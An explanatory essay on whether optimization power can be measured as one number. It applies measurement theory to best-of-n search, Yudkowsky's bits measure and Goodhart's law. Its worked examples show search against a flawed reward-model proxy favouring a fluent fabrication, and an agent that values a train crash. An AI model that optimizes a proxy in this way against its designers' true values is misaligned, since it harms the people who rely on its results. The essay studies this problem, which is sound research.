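# Measuring optimization power by the optimizer's own target ordering

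## Optimization power and the objection from worse outcomes

Optimization power measures how strongly a process steers events toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering. A chess program steers games toward positions it has won, an engineer steers metal toward a car that runs, and natural selection, which has no mind, steers populations toward genes that leave more copies of themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the measure in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wanted to discuss what an artificial intelligence might do to the world without first arguing over whether a machine can be "really intelligent". He thought it was enough for that purpose to know how well the machine hits its targets.

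An optimizer here is any process that makes highly ranked outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be, whether or not the process wants anything. Random search and trained AI agents both qualify. The choice of ranking matters, and there are often two. The *target ordering* is the ranking the optimizer uses to search or select. The *evaluation ordering* is the ranking someone else uses to judge the result, and it usually reflects what the designer values.

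Designers would like the two orderings to coincide, but checking true value tends to take a lot of time and resources. So they give the search a *proxy*, a score that stands in for true value, and the proxy supplies the target ordering. Extra search against an imperfect proxy can leave the designer with a worse outcome than less search would have. This makes it hard to interpret a single number for optimization power, because if a stronger optimizer delivers worse results, it is no longer obvious what "stronger" means.

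### Yudkowsky's measure

The measure has two inputs. One is the optimizer's ordering of the outcomes, where an outcome is any way things could turn out. The other is a measure on the space of outcomes, which in simple cases means counting them and in general means a probability distribution. This distribution is the *baseline*: it gives the chance of each outcome if the optimizer were absent. To score an outcome x that the optimizer has achieved, add up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

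optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as x)

If an optimizer reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight rank at least that high. A random pick would do at least as well one time in four, so the optimization power is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome scores 3 bits, and reaching the worst scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, and according to *Optimization*, 20 bits are enough to hit a target that is one in a million.

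The logarithm is a convenience. Most real optimizers produce results so improbable that raw fractions become unwieldy; someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Hitting a one-in-four target (2 bits) and, independently, a one-in-eight target (3 bits) is a one-in-thirty-two result (5 bits). Multiplying powers of 2 is equivalent to adding their exponents, so mathematics gives no reason to prefer an additive representation to a multiplicative one, as Suppes (2009) points out in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*.

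Both inputs affect the score. Yudkowsky's usual example is a Toyota Corolla. Working Corollas and anything better make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms. They make up a much larger fraction of the running vehicles that could be built from the same atoms, so the same car scores fewer bits when compared only with those.

Yudkowsky's definition measures optimization power against the process's own preference ordering. He adds that powerful optimizers need not share our ordering, and that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good. Because the ordering belongs to the process, an observer usually has to infer it, and careless inference can find optimization power anywhere. If a coin is flipped 30 times, the resulting string ranks first in *some* ordering, and relative to that ordering the coin has exerted 30 bits of optimization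 power. To guard against this, Yudkowsky holds that crediting a process with a goal and a degree of power is justified only if it shortens the total description of what the process goes on to do. A random string fails this test, and so does a coin that always lands heads, because crediting the coin with a goal would not make the description "it always lands heads" any shorter.

Optimization power is calculated from the outcome achieved, so it can reflect luck. A single random draw from the eight outcomes has a one-in-eight chance of scoring 3 bits. The calculation also leaves out the resources used. A reader commenting under *Optimization* objected that the best algorithm by this standard is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. Yudkowsky had distinguished power from intelligence for this reason, and in the post he suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power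 by the resources used. "More optimization" can therefore mean either more effort or a higher-ranked result, and people confuse the two.

He offered the number as an ideal to approximate and did not expect anyone to calculate it exactly for real problems. Later writers looked for a better formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, both from 2023. The sequel sets out formal requirements for a measure and shows that no measure can satisfy them all.

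### Searching against a proxy

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is *best-of-n*: draw n outcomes from the baseline and keep the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI analyzes this method in a post on the mathematics of proxies, where the outcomes are answers written by a language model. Having people check every answer for helpfulness or accuracy is too expensive, so OpenAI trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences, and uses its predictions as the proxy. Best-of-n looks crude, but it can compete with more sophisticated methods. In WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that browses the web to answer questions, keeping the best of 64 answers beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself toward higher scores. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites.

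OpenAI's post uses the mean true value of the results to measure how well the search has served the real objective. To measure how much optimization has taken place, it uses the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its baseline probability, averaged over the new distribution. The unit is bits if the logarithm has base 2 and nats if it is the natural logarithm.

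KL divergence is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure. If a searcher keeps drawing from the baseline distribution until an outcome falls in some chosen subset, the KL divergence from the baseline is minus the logarithm of the subset's baseline probability. When the subset is the top two of eight equally likely outcomes, this is 2 bits, as before. For best-of-n, when no two outcomes tie, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This grows slowly with n, reaching 10 nats when n is about 60,000.

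Ten nats is also roughly how far OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarizing text, before the true objective started to fall. That figure dates from the GPT-3 era, and OpenAI hoped to get much further with better reward models, so the exact distance should not carry much weight. The turn itself should. Up to a point, optimizing the proxy improved what people cared about, and past that point more of the same made it worse. (The post treats human preferences as the true objective, while granting that even these can miss what matters.)

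OpenAI attributes the turn to Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds. In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals true value plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* kind, the intervention breaks the link between them, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the *adversarial* kind, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. A common example is the supposed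 bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. With simple random noise, high scorers still tend to be better than average, though less good than they look, but in the other three kinds further selection can do harm.

Manheim and Garrabrant also write that the importance of these effects depends on "the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy", and most people who worry about proxies would agree. The phrase presupposes that optimization power comes in amounts, as length and weight do, and there is a well-developed theory of what that requires.

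### What it takes to measure something like a length

Many things can be ranked by degree but not measured in amounts that can be added. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the difference in hardness between 2 and 3 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives both examples and contrasts them with length and weight.

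Length has two things going for it. There is an ordering: lay two rods side by side and see which sticks out. There is also an operation for combining: lay the rods end to end and they make a new, longer rod. (For weight, a pan balance gives the ordering, and heaping two objects in one pan combines them.) A numerical scale for length has to respect both. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, state the requirement as a function f that gives every object a positive number, such that

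- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ranks at least as high as b, and
- f(a combined with b) = f(a) + f(b).

Measurement theorists call such a function an additive representation. One can exist only if the objects obey certain rules, which follow from ordinary arithmetic. *Positivity* is the rule that combining a thing with another always yields more than the first alone, because adding a positive number always gives a larger number. *Monotonicity* is the rule that a ranks at least as high as b if and only if a combined with c ranks at least as high as b combined with c, because adding the same number to both sides of an inequality, or subtracting it, preserves the direction. The order and grouping in which one combines things must also make no difference. The *Archimedean condition* is that no object is infinitely larger than another. However short a rod is, enough copies of it laid end to end will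 reach past any other rod.

Narens and Luce (1986) emphasize in *Measurement* that these rules are necessary for any additive representation. One clear violation of positivity or monotonicity therefore rules out every additive scale for that ordering and that way of combining, whatever the choice of f.

Otto Hölder proved the converse in 1901. If an ordering and a combining operation obey these rules, together with a technical condition that guarantees arbitrarily small objects, then an additive representation exists. It is unique up to the choice of unit, meaning that any two acceptable scales differ only by a constant factor, as metres and feet do. Choosing one rod to have length 1 therefore fixes the length of every other rod. Later work showed that the technical condition is unnecessary if the Archimedean condition is stated differently. If optimization power met Hölder's conditions,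 it would be a single number in the same sense that length is.

### The objection

Applying this to searches requires a way to combine them. The obvious way is *pooling*, which means running two searches that share an ordering and keeping the higher-ranked of the two results. Pooling best-of-2 with best-of-3 gives best-of-5, because the better of the two winners is the best of all five draws. The order and grouping of the searches make no difference, just as they make no difference when rods are laid end to end.

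We also need a way to rank searches. A designer who is affected by the results will want to rank searches by the mean true value they deliver, and the objection starts from that ranking.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes with proxy scores from 1 to 8. True value equals the proxy score, except that the outcome scoring 8 has a true value of 0. For example, the outcomes could be eight chatbot answers, graded by a reward model that scores seven of them perfectly but gives its highest score to a fluent fabrication. The searcher runs best-of-n, drawing with replacement.

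| Draws (n) | Chance of keeping the outcome that scores 8 | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 23.4% | 5.81 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 33.0% | 6.47 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 41.4% | 6.86 | 3.55 |
| 8 | 65.6% | 7.53 | 2.28 |
| 16 | 88.2% | 7.87 | 0.82 |

Each extra draw makes the search less likely to end with a low-scoring outcome but more likely to find the worthless outcome that scores highest. The chance of missing that outcome in all n draws is (7/8)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Mean true value rises from 3.50 to 3.94 with the second draw, because the first effect is still larger, and falls with each draw after that. By 16 draws, the search keeps the worthless outcome almost nine times in ten, and the designer would have done far better on average by taking one answer at random. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal failure, since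 the proxy is accurate for every outcome except the one it scores highest.

Pooling two best-of-2 searches, each with a mean true value of 3.94, gives a best-of-4 search with a mean true value of 3.55, which is worse than either search alone. Mean true value therefore fails positivity, which length satisfies because two rods laid end to end are longer than either one.

Monotonicity fails as well. Best-of-2 scores 3.94 and best-of-1 scores 3.50, but the order reverses when each is pooled with another best-of-2. The first pool becomes best-of-4, which scores 3.55, and the second becomes best-of-3, which scores 3.83. A designer who already runs two draws and can add either search should therefore add the worse one.

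The Archimedean condition also fails. Best-of-16 has a mean of 0.82, and pooling it with any number of copies of itself only moves the mean closer to 0, so the mean never returns to the 3.50 of a single random draw.

Some of these figures differ only slightly, but they are exact averages with no sampling error, and a violation of any size is enough. So no number can both rank these searches by the true value they deliver and add up when the searches are pooled. The example is artificial, but OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs showed the same rise and fall in real systems. The objection therefore does not depend on a freak case, though it takes further argument to say which proxies behave this way.

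The failure of positivity is less damaging than it might first seem. People have declared things unmeasurable too early before. In 1940 most members of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible, because nobody could find the right combining operations. Narens and Luce describe the numerical scales later developed for things that do not add the way lengths of rods do. Mixing two gases of different temperatures gives a result no hotter than the hotter gas, so positivity fails, yet temperature has a perfectly good scale, on which mixing corresponds to taking a weighted average. If positivity were the only property that failed, optimization power might be that kind of quantity.

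The failure of monotonicity is more serious. Even averaging scales, such as temperature, require monotonicity. If one gas is hotter than another, mixing each in the same proportion with a third leaves the first mixture hotter. Ranking searches by true value violates this requirement. A designer who knows that one search is better than another still cannot tell which of them to add to a search already under way. A "power" that behaved like this would be of little use for comparing optimizers, let alone for predicting what happens when someone makes one of them stronger.

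However, the objection has a weakness in its choice of ranking. Best-of-n selects the draw with the highest proxy score and never uses true value. The mean proxy score in the table rises with every extra draw, from 4.50 to 7.87. The reversals appear only in the last column, which ranks the searches by an ordering that none of them used. This leaves open whether the reversals count against the idea that optimization power is a single number, or only against using the evaluation ordering to measure it.

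## The reply that search always gains on the ordering it searches

On this reply, searches are still combined by pooling, but they are ranked by how well their results do on the target ordering rather than by true value, because the target ordering is the only one that best-of-n uses. The failures of positivity and monotonicity then disappear. More search gives a better result by the standard that the search applies, and if the designer is unhappy with the result, the fault lies in the choice of proxy.

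### Comparing searches with random results

A search that samples at random can return a different outcome each time, so comparing two searches means comparing two probability distributions. The comparison in this reply has to use only ranks, because a mean proxy score depends on the gaps between scores, and an ordering has no gaps. In the eight-outcome example, the top score could change from 8 to 800 without affecting anything best-of-n does.

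*Stochastic dominance* is such a comparison. Search A's results stochastically dominate search B's if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to return something that ranks at least as high, and for at least one outcome A is more likely to. A then has the higher mean under every scoring that respects the ordering, so stretching the scores cannot reverse the comparison.

Some pairs of searches cannot be ranked this way. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a 2024 post, describes one agent that reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, and another that reaches the second best state 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The first agent is more likely to reach the best state, but the second is far more likely to reach at least the second best. The post concludes that deciding which agent optimizes more requires a numerical value for each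 state, not just an ordering. That is right for pairs like this one, but an ordering is enough to compare any two best-of-n searches that share it and have the same baseline.

### Why draws add up

Let F(x) be the baseline probability that a single draw ranks no higher than outcome x. Best-of-n returns something no higher than x only if all n draws rank no higher than x. The draws are independent, so

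P(best-of-n ranks no higher than x) = F(x)ⁿ

F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so raising n either lowers this probability or leaves it unchanged. Unless all the outcomes tie, it lowers the probability for at least one x. A best-of-n search with more draws therefore dominates one with fewer.

Pooling a best-of-n search with a best-of-m search keeps the better of their two results. That result is no higher than x only if both results are no higher than x, which has probability F(x)ⁿ × F(x)ᵐ = F(x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. This is the formula for best-of-(n+m), so pooling searches is equivalent to adding their draws.

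The conditions for measuring length then follow from ordinary arithmetic. Positivity holds because n + m is greater than n. Monotonicity holds because n is at least m exactly when n + k is at least m + k. The Archimedean condition holds because enough single draws will outnumber any fixed number of draws. The function f(best-of-n) = n preserves both the ranking and the pooling, so it is an additive representation. It is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, because best-of-n is n single draws pooled together.

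Part of this holds for any kind of search. If a chess program and a random search are judged by the same ordering, and someone keeps the higher-ranked of their results, it ranks at least as high as both. This is true in every run, whereas the dominance proof concerns only probabilities.

The eight-outcome example shows the difference that the ranking makes. Pooling two best-of-2 searches lowered mean true value, but it raises the mean proxy score from 5.81 to 6.86. On true value, a designer already running two draws did better to add one draw than to add two. On the proxy, adding one draw gives 6.47 and adding two gives 6.86, so the better search is also the better one to add. None of this depends on the sizes of the scores, because each extra draw improves the chance of clearing every threshold above the lowest score:

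| Draws (n) | Chance of scoring at least 3 | At least 5 | At least 7 | Exactly 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 43.8% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 87.5% | 57.8% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93.8% | 68.4% | 41.4% |

The original reversal does not depend on averaging true values, because a single random draw stochastically dominates best-of-16 on true value. The single draw has an 87.5% chance of returning an answer with any value, against 11.8% for best-of-16. It also has a better chance of returning the most valuable answer, 12.5% against 10.8%. The harm to the designer is real, so the reply has to rest on the fact that the harm appears in an ordering the search never used.

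### Equal search buys equal rank

A sceptic could accept the proof and still object that n is only a count of draws. Counts naturally add up, and nothing so far shows that nine draws for one target have anything in common with nine draws for another. If they had nothing in common, each target would have its own scale, and there would be no general quantity called optimization power.

The best answer to the sceptic is that equal numbers of draws buy equal rank, whatever the target. Suppose the proxy score is continuous, so that ties never occur. Give each outcome a baseline quantile, meaning the fraction of baseline draws that score lower. An outcome at quantile 0.9 beats 90% of random draws. Then:

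1. A single random draw has a quantile that is uniform between 0 and 1. It has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom tenth, a 20% chance of landing in the bottom fifth, and so on.
2. The draw with the highest score also has the highest quantile. Best-of-n therefore reaches a quantile U that is the largest of n independent uniform numbers.
3. The largest is at most u only if all n are, so P(U ≤ u) = uⁿ.
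4. Differentiating gives the density nuⁿ⁻¹, which statisticians call the Beta(n,1) distribution.
5. The mean of U is the integral of u × nuⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

The mean quantile of the best draw is 0.5 for one draw, 0.9 for nine draws and 0.99 for 99 draws, whatever the score measures. Nine draws reach the 90th percentile of helpfulness on average if the search selects for helpfulness, or of length if it selects for length. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. They also show that with 64 draws, about half the results come from the highest-scoring 1% of the baseline.

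A quicker way to derive n/(n + 1) is to add one fresh draw from the baseline to the n draws. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n beats it the rest of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this win rate along with the KL divergence, and notes that both are the same for any set of prompts because they depend only on n.

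Quantiles translate directly into Yudkowsky's bits. If an outcome sits at quantile u, a random draw has probability 1 − u of doing at least as well, so the outcome scores −log₂(1 − u) bits. That is 3.3 bits at quantile 0.9 and 6.6 bits at quantile 0.99. Since the distribution of quantiles depends only on n, the distribution of bits does too. (The draws are what add up under pooling. Bits grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws.)

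The result extends to searchers that do not keep the best answer. *OrderGrad* (2026) gives the mean of the jth lowest of k uniform draws as j/(k + 1). A searcher that keeps the second best of nine answers therefore averages the 80th percentile on every continuous score.

Real scores often tie, and this weakens the result. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) adapts the argument to a finite list of outcomes with distinct scores. Each outcome occupies a segment of a line from 0 to 1, arranged in order of score, with length equal to its baseline probability. Best-of-n is equivalent to picking n random points on the line and returning the outcome whose segment contains the rightmost point. If two points land in the same segment, the second adds nothing.

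*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which grades answers by their rank among other answers to the same prompt, shows that ties can only pull the mean rank below n/(n + 1). The loss is small in the eight-outcome example. If each outcome is placed at the middle of its segment, the mean quantile is 79.5% for best-of-4 and 92.1% for best-of-16, compared with 80% and 94.1% for a continuous score. The loss is much larger for a coarse target. If half of all outcomes pass a test and the other half fail, every passing outcome has a quantile of 75%, and no amount of search can raise the mean above that. The same amount of search therefore gives about the same mean rank on finely graded targets, but not on pass-or-fail ones.

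The value of reaching a given rank also depends on the target. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) expresses the mean reward of best-of-n as the reward at each quantile, averaged over the Beta(n,1) distribution. The choice of n affects how far up the ranking the search gets, but not the reward at each rank. Where outcomes are nearly identical, the 99th percentile may be barely better than the median.

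Gui and colleagues apply the same formula to true value. Let Q(u) be the mean true value of outcomes at proxy quantile u. The mean true value of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

This strongly supports the reply. The amount of search affects V only through the term nuⁿ⁻¹, and the proxy's relation to true value affects V only through Q. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. In the eight-outcome example, Q climbs from 1 to 7 and then drops to 0 over the last eighth of the range, and that drop causes all of the objection's reversals.

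The argument depends on blind sampling, which ignores how the outcomes relate to one another. A reader commenting under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest peak in a mountain range, even if a random pick is equally unlikely to land on either summit. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the structure of the space relative to a particular search method. Random sampling takes the same effort in both landscapes. A searcher that always steps uphill reaches the lone summit quickly but can get stuck on a minor peak in the range, so equal effort does not guarantee it equal rank. A defender can still compare the two climbs by the rank they reach, but not by the number of steps they take.

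### Where the parts of the reply come from

Nobody appears to have stated the whole reply in terms of measurement theory. Its parts come from people working on other problems.

Yudkowsky holds that a mind's power is relative to its own preference ordering, and he gives a reason to expect gains on that ordering to bring losses elsewhere. Suppose a single switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. Forcing the switch to the safe setting removes one bit of disorder from something people care about. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. The added disorder is harmless in this example, but the same kind of trade can be bad when a proxy omits something the designer cares about.

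Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering over time. He imagines space probes landing on a cratered planet and rolling downhill until they cluster at the bottom. The ordering in this example puts lower positions ahead of higher ones, and the crater optimizes for it even though nothing in the crater has a preference. Altair treats the ordering as an input because, for any ordering, one can imagine a process that moves a system up it.

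Altair uses Yudkowsky's number to measure how far up the ordering a state is, and measures change by the difference between two states' numbers. Moving from the fourth best of eight equally likely states to the second best counts as 1 bit of optimization, and moving back counts as −1 bit. Earlier, in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), he worried that ranks don't show how much better one world is than another, and he looked for a formula based on expected utility. By 2023 he held that measuring optimization doesn't require any notion of how much better one state is than another.

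In *Order-theoretic optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that uses the same definition, notes that an ordering shows whether a system is climbing, but comparing how strongly two systems climb usually requires something more, such as a probability measure. The reply uses the baseline for this.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this reply in full. The paper gives an agent an optimizing power k and its own value function, and evaluates the results by a separate human value function. Under the paper's definition, the expected value of the agent's target never falls as k rises, but there is no limit on how far human value can fall.

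One of their examples is a railway junction where an agent sets the switches for two trains. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. One optimizer that fits their definition multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by e raised to the power of k times the agent's value for that outcome, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, raising k from 0 to 10 increases the mean value from 0.75 to 0.96 by the agent's standard but reduces it from 0.50 to 0.26 by the human standard.

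Cross and colleagues' definition differs from the reply in two ways. It requires a gain on the target, whereas in best-of-n the gain follows from how the search works. It also has no rule for combining two optimizers, so it cannot show that k adds up the way length does. The square of k would satisfy the definition equally well.

### Searches that cannot improve

Cross and colleagues also allow an optimizer that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as k is above zero. More power can't improve its outcome after that, so this perfect maximizer is a problem for the reply even in the ideal case, where the search makes no mistakes about its own ordering.

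Pooling a perfect maximizer with any other search gives the same result as the maximizer alone, so positivity fails. The Archimedean condition fails too, because no finite number of draws is certain to find the top outcome. In the eight-outcome example, 100 draws still miss it about 1.6 times in a million. Half of monotonicity also fails, because best-of-2 beats best-of-1, but the two tie once each is pooled with a perfect maximizer. An additive scale would have to give every other search a power of zero, but its values must be positive.

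Perfect maximizers exist in practice. According to the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, programmers had by 2008 written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. Any search that can check every item on a finite list is also perfect once it finishes.

The defender answers that the scale covers only searches short of perfection. For every finite n there is a stronger search, and the perfect maximizer is a limit that none of them reaches. Speed in physics is similar. Adding any speed to the speed of light gives the speed of light again, but physicists can still measure slower motion along a line on an additive scale called rapidity. Excluding perfect searches also matters little in practice for large problems, since no search could try every arrangement of the atoms in a car.

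The scale becomes less informative near the top. Going from 16 draws to 32 in the eight-outcome example doubles the number but raises the mean proxy score only from 7.87 to 7.99. Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, assigns exactly 3 bits to a search that always returns the best of eight equally likely outcomes, which no finite number of draws can match. Anyone who defends the additive scale has to accept that it measures the amount of search, and that two searches far apart on it can have nearly identical results.

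## The view that the reply concedes target-relativity

The reply saves optimization power by measuring each search on its own ordering. Some people will think this concedes half of what the reply set out to defend. If a search has a definite power only on the ordering it uses, every figure describes power at a particular task, and we still need a way to compare it with power at a different task. People who hold this view accept the reply's mathematics but think it establishes less than it seems to.

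To call optimization power "a single scalar", meaning a quantity that one number can express, is to make one of two claims:

- The *within-target* claim is that each optimizer has one number once its target is fixed, and that these numbers correctly rank the optimizers that share the target.
- The *across-target* claim is that one number ranks all optimizers, whatever each of them is searching for.

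The reply proves the within-target claim for best-of-n. This is enough to make sense of Manheim and Garrabrant's phrase about the amount of power directed at optimizing a proxy, because the phrase specifies the target. But it does not give a meaning to the claim that one AI system is a more powerful optimizer than another when no target is specified.

### Pooling across targets

The reply's additive scale depends on pooling, which keeps the higher-ranked of two results. Suppose one search is for helpful chatbot answers and another is for short ones. The first returns a thorough page and the second a single word. The two searches rank answers differently, so pooling them is undefined until someone chooses which ranking to use.

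Choosing between the two searches' winners doesn't fix the scale. Suppose the helpfulness search is best-of-9, the shortness search is best-of-100, and the two scores are continuous and statistically independent. The winner of the shortness search is then no more likely to be helpful than a random answer, so choosing the more helpful of the two winners does exactly as well on helpfulness as best-of-10. Similarly, choosing the shorter winner does as well on shortness as best-of-101. An additive scale that covered both searches would have to give 109 in both cases.

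A steel rod and a wooden rod can be laid end to end as easily as two steel ones, so one scale of length covers both. But the reply's proof builds separate scales for helpfulness and shortness, and no step connects them.

A defender could instead combine searches by letting each keep its own result and adding up the bits. Yudkowsky's bits do add in this way when the results are independent. But a reader commenting under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a robot that always leaves a puzzle in the best of its eight equally likely states scores 3 bits, and scores 6 if it is given the puzzle twice, although it hasn't become any better at puzzles. The reader suggested calling the running total the optimization *pressure* exerted, and keeping the word "power" for the expected bits per attempt. The sum therefore measures the total work done. Adding bits across targets also assumes that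 a bit on one target is worth a bit on another, which is what a defender of the across-target claim needs to show.

### Searches that each outrank the other

The eight-outcome example shows what goes wrong if we skip pooling and rank searches by their results. Suppose one search runs best-of-16 on the proxy, while another can somehow check true value directly and runs best-of-2 on it.

| Search | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
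|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on the proxy | 7.87 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-2 on true value | 4.94 | 4.81 |

Each search does better than the other on its own ordering. This also holds under stochastic dominance, so it doesn't depend on averaging. It happens even though the two orderings differ only in where they place one outcome.

A defender of the reply can still correctly say that the first search used 16 draws and the second used 2, which is a fair comparison of how much each searched. But this doesn't show that the first search gets better results, because "better" depends on an ordering and the two available orderings disagree. A designer who cared about true value would pick the worse search if they chose by number of draws.

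A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a purer version of the problem, in which two agents are identical except that the first has an easy goal and the second has an impossibly difficult one. A measure of optimization could rate them equal, because they are the same machine, or rate the first higher, because it succeeds. The commenter concludes that measures based on utilities can only compare agents with the same utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Another participant answers that the first agent probably has more optimization power, but grants that comparisons between different utility functions can be unfair.

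Each answer fits something people mean by "power". The agents are equal if power means what the machine could do with a new goal, but unequal if it means how far each has moved the world toward its present goal. The across-target claim requires one number to measure both, which is impossible in this case.

### The baseline and the environment

Yudkowsky's figure also depends on the baseline, as several cases in the same discussion show. In one, an agent can press either of two buttons with the same effort. One produces the best possible world by the agent's standards and the other produces a taco, and pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The same commenter points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If the same person with the same goal would end up with a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, getting one scores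 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The commenter also hesitates to credit someone with great optimization power merely because they are perfectly happy watching television at home.

The taco case doesn't clearly count against the measure. Finding a taco in a desert is more impressive than finding one in Berkeley, and the baseline reflects this. The commenter accepts that a suitable baseline would do so, but replies that working out the baseline is then "the entire problem". To know how unlikely a taco is in the desert, one must already know what makes some goals harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

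The baseline cannot be left out either. Another commenter proposes a ranking that puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways in which they could break. Anyone who just counts outcomes will conclude that everything in the universe is a superb optimizer, because it always reaches the best of those outcomes. Only a baseline that gives the broken-physics outcomes almost no probability avoids this conclusion.

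A participant who defends the measure gives a simpler example. Someone builds a room-tidying robot and believes that without it the room would be untidy with probability 2047/2048. The robot tidies the room and scores −log₂(1/2048), or 11 bits. Critics had complained that this makes optimization power depend on an observer's beliefs. The defender answers that one can replace talk of beliefs with a controlled experiment, setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens each time.

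This is a good answer to the charge that the number is subjective, but it doesn't make the number a property of the robot alone. The same robot making the same movements would score only 1 bit in the flat of someone who tidies up half the time anyway. So when a buyer compares an 11-bit robot with a 1-bit robot, the difference in scores may come entirely from the flats.

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, finds a difficulty in the phrase "without the optimizer". In *Meaning and Agency* (2023) he discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives him to the airport through a strange city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. As a baseline for measuring the friend's optimization power, Yudkowsky imagines the car turning at random at each junction and asks how often it would do as well. But he actually believes that the car will reach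 the airport whichever turns it takes, because he knows that a competent friend is driving. To get the baseline, he has to forget the friend and keep the rest of his knowledge fixed.

A commenter replies to Demski that one can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the friend's place and measuring the difference. Demski agrees that many cases are clear but doubts that a satisfying general rule exists. To delete an agent from a picture of the world, one must first identify its boundaries, so he suspects that any written procedure would need an "agency detector" at some point. The result also depends on the choice of substitute. A typical driver would usually find the airport and a driver acting at random almost never would, so the same friend scores a few bits when compared with the typical driver and a great many when compared with the random one.

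Two people who both report bits may be reporting different quantities. David Manheim, co-author of the fourfold classification of Goodhart failures, has objected that entropy does not allow a straightforward comparison between different types of optimization. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, regardless of how the outcomes are ranked. A process that always ends in the worst of eight equally likely outcomes has removed 3 bits of entropy but has an optimization power of 0.

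### Bits as a common unit

Defenders of the across-target claim can reply that all this only requires stating the baseline carefully. A given number of draws gives the same mean percentile on every finely graded target, and percentiles convert into bits, so two optimizers with unrelated goals can both be measured in bits.

Yudkowsky wanted his measure partly to help in "comparing minds with different preferences", as he puts it in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008). There he considers scoring a system by the average utility it achieves, but rejects the idea because the units of utility are arbitrary. Adding 3 to every value of a utility function, or multiplying every value by 5, doesn't change which choices it favors. Average utility can therefore compare one system's performance on different occasions, as long as its utility function stays fixed, but it can't compare systems with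 different utility functions. His measure instead uses the rarity of equally good outcomes, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit.

He is right that bits provide a common unit. The unit measures how improbable a result is under the baseline, so the defender still has to show that equal improbability amounts to equal power. If it does, equal bits should go with roughly equal difficulty or roughly equal effects on the world.

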